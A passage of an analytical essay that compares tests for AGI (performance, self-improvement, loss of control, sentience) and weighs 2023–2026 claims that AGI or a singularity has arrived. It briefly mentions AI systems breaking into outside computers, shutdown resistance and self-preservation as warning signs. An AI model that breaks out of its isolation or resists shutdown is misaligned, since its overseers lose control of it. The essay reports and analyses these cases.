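Imagine 1,000 systems like this one. About 300 are general, and 180 of those pass. The other 700 aren't general, but 210 of them pass too. So 390 systems pass, and 180 of them are general, which is 46%. In symbols, with G for "the system is general":

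P(G | pass) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.46

Of the 610 systems that fail, 120 are general, so a failure lowers the probability that a system is general to about 20%. If the test were a definition, that probability would be 100% after a pass and 0% after a failure.

How much a pass raises the probability that a system is general depends on how much more often general systems pass than systems that aren't general. If developers trained their systems to do well on this test, and half of those that aren't general then passed, a pass would raise the probability only to 34%. If both kinds of system passed equally often, a pass wouldn't change the probability.

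Passing a second test with the same pass rates would raise the probability that a system is general from 46% to 63%, but only if the tests were independent, meaning that the result of one wouldn't help predict the result of the other once we knew whether the system was general. A habit of ignoring instructions may lead a system to pass tests of both self-preservation and lost control. Counting those tests as independent would then exaggerate the evidence.

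Pass rates can also differ between populations. *From cacophony to hierarchy* discusses work by Bayne and colleagues on this problem in tests for consciousness, which become less reliable the less the beings tested resemble the humans on whom researchers checked the tests. Similarly, passing a bar exam is decent evidence that a person can handle unfamiliar legal work, but weaker evidence that a machine can if it has read thousands of past exam papers.

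### Which test suits which purpose

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts with different strategic implications. People may disagree about the right test only because they want it for different purposes.

A court or company deciding whether AGI has arrived needs a test whose result independent examiners can reproduce. A performance test is the best choice, provided that someone fixes the tasks, comparison group and pass mark in advance. Its supporters can also say that it measures what "general intelligence" seems to mean, the ability to do many different things well, without requiring an answer to any question about the machine's inner life. The 46% in the example would be far too low for this purpose.

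Forecasters need a dated event or a measurable trend. Performance tests can provide these, but supporters of the self-improvement test have a good argument that theirs matters more. If AI research began to accelerate, forecasts based on past trends would predict every other ability too late as well. A useful question is when AI will double the pace of research, by a stated measure.

An early warning has to come while people can still act, even if that means some false alarms. Suppose a safeguard costs $4 million and would prevent a $10 million loss if a system turned out to be general. The safeguard is worth buying once the probability of generality exceeds 40%, so the pass in the example would justify it. The best warning signs are control lapses, resistance to shutdown, and people handing over review and decisions to AI.

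Supporters of the control test can argue that human control matters more than any score, because people who have lost control can no longer act on the results of the other tests. This is a strong reason to watch for early signs of losing control.

The best case for self-preservation as a test is partly practical, since researchers can check for it before release and repeat the experiment. There is also a theoretical case. *From cacophony to hierarchy* suggests that an agent with something at stake has motives that don't depend on outside rewards, so it may keep adapting when its situation changes. If so, self-preservation might contribute to general intelligence as well as to risk.

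Sentience is the right test for deciding whether we owe a machine anything for its own sake. The other tests concern what a machine can do for people or to them, whereas a sentient machine could itself be harmed, even if it performed its tasks badly. Some supporters of the sentience test go further and say that a system without inner states only mimics intelligence, a view that *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes.

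Mistakes about moral status could cause harm in either direction. If people wrongly treated machines as sentient, they might divert resources from humans and animals, or forbid the intrusive monitoring that keeps AI systems safe. Developers who wrongly assumed that machines feel nothing could copy a suffering system thousands of times. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that developers of AGI have a duty of caution partly because of what they might owe to conscious minds they create. Without a decisive test, people can match their precautions to how likely they think sentience is. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a model can suffer might let it leave abusive conversations, which affects other users almost not at all, but still insist on being able to switch it off.

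## Claims that AGI has arrived, put to each test

People who announce that AGI has arrived seldom say which test they are using or what they want the verdict for. Most of the prominent claims since 2023 rest on performance. Self-improvement and loss of control come up mainly when people announce a "singularity" rather than AGI, and none of these people argues that a machine qualifies because it is sentient.

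### Language as a general skill

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made their claim in a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*. Their evidence was that language models could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas considers language "AGI-complete", even though predicting the next word sounds as narrow as playing chess. He means that a system must learn a great deal about the world to master language, and can then take on a much broader range of tasks.

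Human brains separate language from reasoning. Some people with brain damage can no longer speak or understand words but still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate the two so cleanly, and that they can now use other programs for tasks they do poorly. The second point supports a claim about a model together with its tools, which is a different thing to test from the model alone.

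His argument covers breadth but not how well the system has to perform. The models of 2023 could attempt almost anything a person typed, yet GPT-4 scored only 27 out of 100 on the ten-ability test. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how the models learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. This is Chollet's standard of learning efficiency, raised above the human level. No human meets it, so it is a better description of an ideal machine than of general intelligence.

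The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital used an even looser standard in January 2026. Its essay *2026: This is AGI* defined AGI as the ability to figure things out, and cited coding agents that work for long periods and correct their own mistakes. Sequoia gave no list of tasks, comparison group or pass mark, so it is hard to say what would count as failing. The firm also invests in AI companies, so it gains if people believe the claim.

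### The argument in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego, whose fields include philosophy, machine learning and linguistics, made a much more careful case in February 2026. They argued in a *Nature* comment that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes their definition of general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", where clear examples of intelligent beings set the standard for what is sufficient. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in them, beyond "superficial engagement".

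Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence requires sufficient breadth and depth of ability.
2. Individual humans are the clearest examples of general intelligence, so a machine needs no more breadth and depth than an individual human has.
3. The best language models have that much.
4. So the best language models have general intelligence.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, lists four things that Chen and colleagues think general intelligence doesn't require: perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like design, and superhuman ability. No human is perfect or can do everything, so it would be unfair to demand either of a machine. Chen and colleagues think industry leaders have confused matters by asking for flawless reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries. Those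 might make a product profitable, but we don't require them of a person before calling her intelligent.

For the third step, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three increasingly demanding tiers. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy, at about the level of the Turing test. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few humans achieve. They say that frontier models meet the first two tiers, and that the third requires more than general intelligence.

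The evidence for the first tier is weaker than it looks. In a Turing test that other San Diego researchers published in March 2025, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. A machine that talked exactly like a person would win only 50% of the time, since the judges would have to guess. A score of 73% suggests that the judges had a mistaken idea of how people talk, which the model matched better than real people did. Anil Seth similarly calls the Turing test a measure of "human gullibility rather than machine intelligence" in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*.

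The second tier is better evidence, but it also needs careful interpretation. A teenager who wins gold at a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly plan a trip, follow a film and learn a card game. The psychologists behind the ten-ability test found that people who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others. Machines' abilities are much more uneven, so a gold medal is weaker evidence of what else a model can do.

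### Objections that Chen and colleagues answer

Chen and colleagues reply to several familiar objections, usually by finding a person with the same shortcoming:

- Models make things up. People also have false memories and biases, and we still consider them intelligent.
- Models have no body. Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his disability didn't make him less intelligent.
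- Models can't do everything. An octopus can control eight arms independently and we can't, but nobody holds this against us.
- Models don't act on their own. Chen and colleagues say that autonomy isn't part of intelligence, although they think growing autonomy makes responsible design more urgent.

The last reply from Chen and colleagues conflicts with OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". A system built by OpenAI could therefore count as AGI for Chen and colleagues without meeting the company's own definition.

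Another objection is that models only recombine patterns from their training data and will fail on truly new problems. The olympiad results are some evidence against this, because examiners set new problems each year. But Bergen concedes that researchers cannot explain in detail where the models' abilities come from.

These replies are persuasive one at a time, but less so together. Hawking could hardly move, some people with amnesia can't form new memories, and some people with brain injuries confidently make things up. A person with any one of these deficits may still have general intelligence, but it doesn't follow that a being with all of them would. Chen and colleagues need to show that current models have enough other abilities to qualify as generally intelligent, and finding a human example of each deficit doesn't show this.

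The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects instead that Chen and colleagues start by discussing "general intelligence" and slip into "AGI", which many people treat as another word for superintelligence. Readers may therefore hear a bigger claim than the argument supports. Goertzel and Legg settled on "AGI" in about 2002 and mainly meant breadth by it, whereas the post says that people adopted the term recently for something beyond ordinary AI. Chen and colleagues are closer to the older meaning than the post suggests. The post is more convincing when it calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so that the right answer to Chen and colleagues' question is partly yes and partly no.

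### Whether behaviour is enough

Other critics reject the third step because they think good performance on tests doesn't establish general intelligence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues have lowered the standard for AGI, which originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. Benchmarks, they say, test particular skills under controlled conditions, and developers can train models for them. They cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after minor changes to the questions.

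They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. Nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason abstractly. Quattrociocchi and other colleagues later had people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

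That experiment is useful because the difference in process produced a difference in behaviour, which an examiner can find and count. It is much less clear that a difference in process matters if no test could ever reveal it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues base their case partly on a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter from 2007, which in mathematical form is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) · V(π, e)

Here π is the agent and e is an environment, such as a game or a job. V(π, e) is the reward the agent can expect to earn there. K(e) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. Nobody can calculate the total, because no algorithm can work out K(e) in general, but the formula still makes the idea precise.

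This definition doesn't refer to how an agent works. Two agents that earn the same rewards in every environment get the same score, even if one reasons and the other looks up answers in an enormous table. A critic who accepts the definition therefore can't object that language models succeed by the wrong method, though she can argue that they would do badly in environments nobody has tried.

Some of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' other evidence is out of date or was never strong. They cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% in ten years, but that gain depends on how fast firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. Following the mathematician Terence Tao, they also play down models' proofs of open mathematical problems because the problems weren't always hard and the proofs mostly recombined known techniques. That fairly described the results they had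 in mind, but AI has since contributed to much more ambitious ones.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) denies that we can judge people and machines by the same evidence. He points out that we don't fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, whereas we know that language models work by statistically predicting text. He says this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so we don't need to add intelligence to the explanation. To establish AGI, he argues, we'd need behaviour that the mechanism can't fully account for.

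Vannacci says this doesn't make AGI impossible in principle, but it is hard to see how any machine could meet his condition, since a computer's program and data account for everything it does. By the same reasoning, if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons, nobody would ever have been intelligent. We would presumably conclude instead that neurons are how people manage to be intelligent. His reply also exaggerates how much the phrase "statistical prediction" explains. It describes how developers train a model, but not how the trained model solves a particular problem, which is the gap that Bergen admits.

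Salvaggio objects that developers optimise language models to produce text that seems intelligent, so it is circular to treat such text as evidence of intelligence. He would rather say that a model behaves *as if* it knows the law. This is a good objection to the Turing test and to any judgement based on an impression of fluency. It has less force where success doesn't depend on impressing anybody. Salvaggio himself accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and a proof that a computer can check line by line likewise either passes or fails.

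### Brockman, Huang and "the AGI era"

The next major claim came from people selling the technology. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people would later date the creation of AGI to "about this time". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as adding, "I think it might be about this model". He was less tentative in an interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

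Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted "AGI has arrived" three days after the launch. According to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026), OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more to come. Nvidia benefits financially from this demand, but the number of chips used to train a model doesn't show whether it has the capabilities that would make it AGI.

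Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. But gleem, in the physics forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes him as calling the model, Astra, "pretty impressive" and noting several reports that it was a genuine advance. Marcus also felt vindicated, because in some of its best work Astra builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world, as he has long said AI should.

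In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said that OpenAI's own definition exposes serious flaws in the claims about Astra. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but how much a trivial failure matters depends on the definition of AGI. One ordinary task that Astra couldn't do would disqualify it as minimal AGI in Legg's sense. Chen and colleagues wouldn't count that as disqualifying, since they think a general intelligence needn't be able to do everything.

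Goertzel has used Astra and told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. In the first remark he was describing the work Astra did for him, which doesn't mean that it could do all of his work.

### Astra against tests that people wrote down in advance

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field that Goertzel helped to found, published a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, test or threshold, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

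The proposed tests include the Turing test, intelligence tests designed for people, and the "coffee test", in which a robot has to make coffee in a house it has never seen. To pass Nils Nilsson's employment test, a machine must be able to do the jobs that people are paid for. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it, which is close to what Vannacci asks for. For the Lovelace and Turing tests, the AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

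The scores that do exist are uneven. The AGI Society lists these among OpenAI's reported results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Automating office processes | 41.4% |

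These percentages aren't comparable with one another, and without human scores on the same tasks we can't tell whether 41.4% is poor. But they do make it hard to infer general ability from the mathematics results. ARC Prize warned against this kind of inference before Astra existed, saying that a perfect score on its own puzzles would not prove AGI.

The AGI Society also warns against crediting one model with another's achievements. Within days of the two men's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and check it. The internal model's mathematical ability isn't evidence that Astra is AGI.

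Marcus prefers a set of ten tasks he wrote with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage treat success on at least eight as strong evidence that a system is general enough to count as AGI. Ordinary professionals can do some of the tasks, such as writing a persuasive legal brief without inventing any cases. Astra has come close to doing others, including learning new video games quickly and turning written proofs into a form that a computer can verify.

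Three of the ten tasks, however, call for Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. The pass mark is eight, so a system must complete at least one of these three, which almost no human could do. Forrester, a consultancy, therefore complains that some of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. It accepts that AGI has arrived, at a barely competent level.

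Forrester also points out that Marcus helped write the ten-ability definition before he turned to these tasks. Changing the test after a system does well would be unfair, but here it probably made no difference, because Astra is unlikely to meet the ten-ability definition either.

### The singularity

Some executives have made the larger claim of a technological singularity, an idea that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised in a 1993 essay. He predicted that people would create intelligence greater than their own, which would then drive progress much faster than humans could, resulting in a runaway "beyond any hope of control". His singularity therefore combines superhuman performance, self-improvement and loss of control. It can't be more likely than the least likely of the three, so evidence for AGI alone doesn't establish it.

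Demis Hassabis said in May 2026 that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk announced during the summer that the singularity had arrived, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did the same a few weeks later, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Hassabis's claim is much more modest, because his phrase implies that the singularity is still ahead, and he doesn't expect AGI itself until 2028 or 2029.

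Musk's evidence was that AI systems had recently broken into outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. The break-ins were lapses in control, and the mathematics shows how well the systems perform. Neither shows that runaway progress has begun. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the break-ins happened because the systems were not properly isolated. He pointed out that Britain's financial regulator has for years had a safely isolated system for running trading programs. He accepts that AI is slowly taking over the work of improving AI, but sees this as the latest case of people using tools to make better tools, like the compilers that programmers have used for decades.

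Marcus adds that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off", and that greed is the main reason they don't. OpenAI's pauses that summer and autumn support his claim that people can shut systems off, at least for those in its own data centres.

Altman's claim is easier to defend if he means something milder than Vinge did. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, thinks a "gentler singularity" may be under way, in which AI steadily changes work and research, but he sees no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. This milder singularity lacks both the runaway cycle and the loss of human control, two of the three things that made Vinge's idea alarming.

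People might not notice a real singularity when it came. Bostrom compares it to falling into a black hole, where somebody who crosses the event horizon can never return but sees nothing change at that moment. On this view, how normal life seems is no evidence of whether we have crossed the line, and neither is an executive's feeling that we have.

Anil Seth distrusts that feeling for a mathematical reason. Suppose that progress follows an exponential curve, x(t) = e^(kt). The growth over the next s years is then

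x(t + s) / x(t) = e^(ks)

Relative growth on an exponential curve doesn't depend on the date t, so the curve always seems flat behind us and steep ahead. Someone in 1996 had as much reason to feel that everything was about to change as someone does now. Evidence of a runaway would have to show growth faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

Shortly before Huang declared that AGI had arrived, he dismissed talk of the singularity and of AI becoming conscious as "made up". The two statements are consistent if he was thinking of performance, but much harder to reconcile if he meant any of the other tests. He never defined AGI, so these statements are the best clue to what he meant by it.

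### The Riemann hypothesis and superintelligence

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later, Musk wrote that undeniable superintelligence had arrived and welcomed his readers to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that his post didn't name the model he meant or present any evidence.

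The proof looks promising. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes it as machine-verified, and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's judgement that it "seems to be solid". If it holds up, it belongs in Chen and colleagues' third tier of evidence, among breakthroughs that few humans ever achieve. It would then be extraordinary evidence of mathematical ability but weaker evidence of generality, and a mathematician contributed to it. VentureBeat notes that in the recent run of AI-assisted results, human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the output.

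Yann LeCun replied to Musk that we apparently have superintelligence but still don't have cars that can drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. This is a fair objection to the claim that machines now surpass people at everything, but it doesn't affect definitions of AGI that leave out physical skills. As a measure of learning efficiency, the 20-hour figure also leaves out the 17 years a teenager has spent learning how objects move before the first driving lesson.

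Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was more careful than Musk. He wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He thinks models now lack specialised know-how, infrastructure and experiments rather than intelligence. Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reports that he expects AI to conduct AI research on its own soon, so he doesn't claim that it has passed the self-improvement test. He also finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He treats performance, self-improvement and control as separate, with performance arriving first, and calls for the industry to change course before self-improvement and loss of control follow.

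At the other extreme, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible. It says that to build AGI we would have to model systems that mathematics can't adequately model, and that recent audits of benchmarks undermine the claim that rising scores show machines acquiring general abilities. The doubts about benchmarks are reasonable, but the impossibility argument assumes that engineers must model a general intelligence before they can build one. Developers have already trained systems with many abilities that nobody knew how to model, so a supporter of the argument has to explain why general intelligence would be different.

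### The claims against the tests

The table applies the tests to the systems each claim was about. "Self-improvement" here means full automation of AI research, and "loss of control" means that people could not regain control at a reasonable cost.

| Claim | Claimant's own standard | Ten-ability test | Self-improvement | Loss of control | Sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, models of 2023 | Met: breadth was enough | Not met: GPT-4 scored 27 of 100 | Not met: people led the research | Not met: developers could withdraw the models | Undetermined: no agreed test |
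| Sequoia, agents of January 2026 | Undetermined: no pass mark | Undetermined: no official score, though GPT-5 had only 57 | Not met: people led nearly all the research | Not met: people could stop the agents | Undetermined: no agreed test |
| Chen and colleagues, models of early 2026 | Met if the first two tiers are enough | Undetermined: no official score, though GPT-5 had only 57 | Not met: Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research in February | Not met: people could stop the models | Undetermined: no agreed test |
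| Brockman and Huang, GPT-6 Astra | Undetermined: they gave no standard | Undetermined: no official score, but probably not met | Not met: people set OpenAI's research priorities | Not met: OpenAI could pause its models | Undetermined: no agreed test |
| Musk, November 2026 | Undetermined: he gave no standard | Undetermined: he named no system | Not met: no laboratory has reported full automation | Not met: no known system has resisted all efforts to stop it | Undetermined: no agreed test |

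Looser definitions would change some of these entries. Under the EU's standard of reliable control, the incidents of 2026 would arguably count as a pass. If self-improvement only meant that AI contributes to building its successors, every claim in the table would pass that test. Some people add a wish to survive to the sentience test, but this doesn't help any of the claims, since most models researchers have tested stop when clearly instructed to.

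Aguilera Briones also tested a simplified claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against the families of definition in his preprint. The claim held under the definition based on performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing or learning efficiency. Under the economic definition, it could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing workers. The view that AGI has no single definition rules out a verdict on any such claim.

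He thinks the claim sounds convincing because it pairs an easy requirement, "many" tasks, with an impressive comparison group. Hendrycks and colleagues, who chose that comparison group, require a system to match it on every ability.

His result is based on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and part of it may be out of date. The best competition entry he could cite had solved 24% of the private problems in an earlier version of ARC-AGI. Astra's results on the newer version make the verdict on learning efficiency much closer, but don't reverse it.

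### Who may declare AGI when money depends on it

For several years, OpenAI's board could decide whether AGI had arrived for the purposes of the company's deal with Microsoft. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The two companies therefore had opposite interests in that decision. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* notes that Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's technology as soon as the board declared that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

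The charter's phrase about "most economically valuable work" was too vague to settle such a dispute. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces what replaced it. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under an agreement from the previous year, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Accountants could probably have agreed on whether a company had earned that much, but the test was about what systems were *able* to earn, which is still open to dispute.

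When the companies gave the final decision to an expert panel in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) set out what would follow from a verified declaration:

- Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to selling access to its models through the Azure cloud service.
- OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

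Microsoft had already protected itself against the worst outcome by extending its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. OpenAI still had a strong financial reason to want the panel to confirm AGI. Microsoft's reason to want the panel to reject the claim was weaker than before, since it also owned about 27% of OpenAI. The announcement named neither the panel's members nor the definition they would use. In February 2026 the companies said that their contract's definition hadn't changed, but they didn't publish it.

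The panel never had to decide. In April 2026 the companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 at the same percentage, up to a fixed total. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* describes these payments as "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* agrees.

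Brockman made his remarks about Astra a little over four months later. As far as the published terms show, the remarks didn't change what either company owed the other. A formal declaration at the start of the year would have gone to the panel, whose experts would have had to choose a definition and defend it. Now no one has the authority to confirm or reject an executive's claim that AGI has arrived.

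Aguilera Briones argues that public institutions need "definitional sovereignty", the capacity to contest, certify and revise a definition that somebody else wrote. If a law took effect when AGI arrived but let companies define AGI, the government would depend on them to know when the law applied, just as Microsoft in 2019 depended on OpenAI's board to tell it when its rights had changed.
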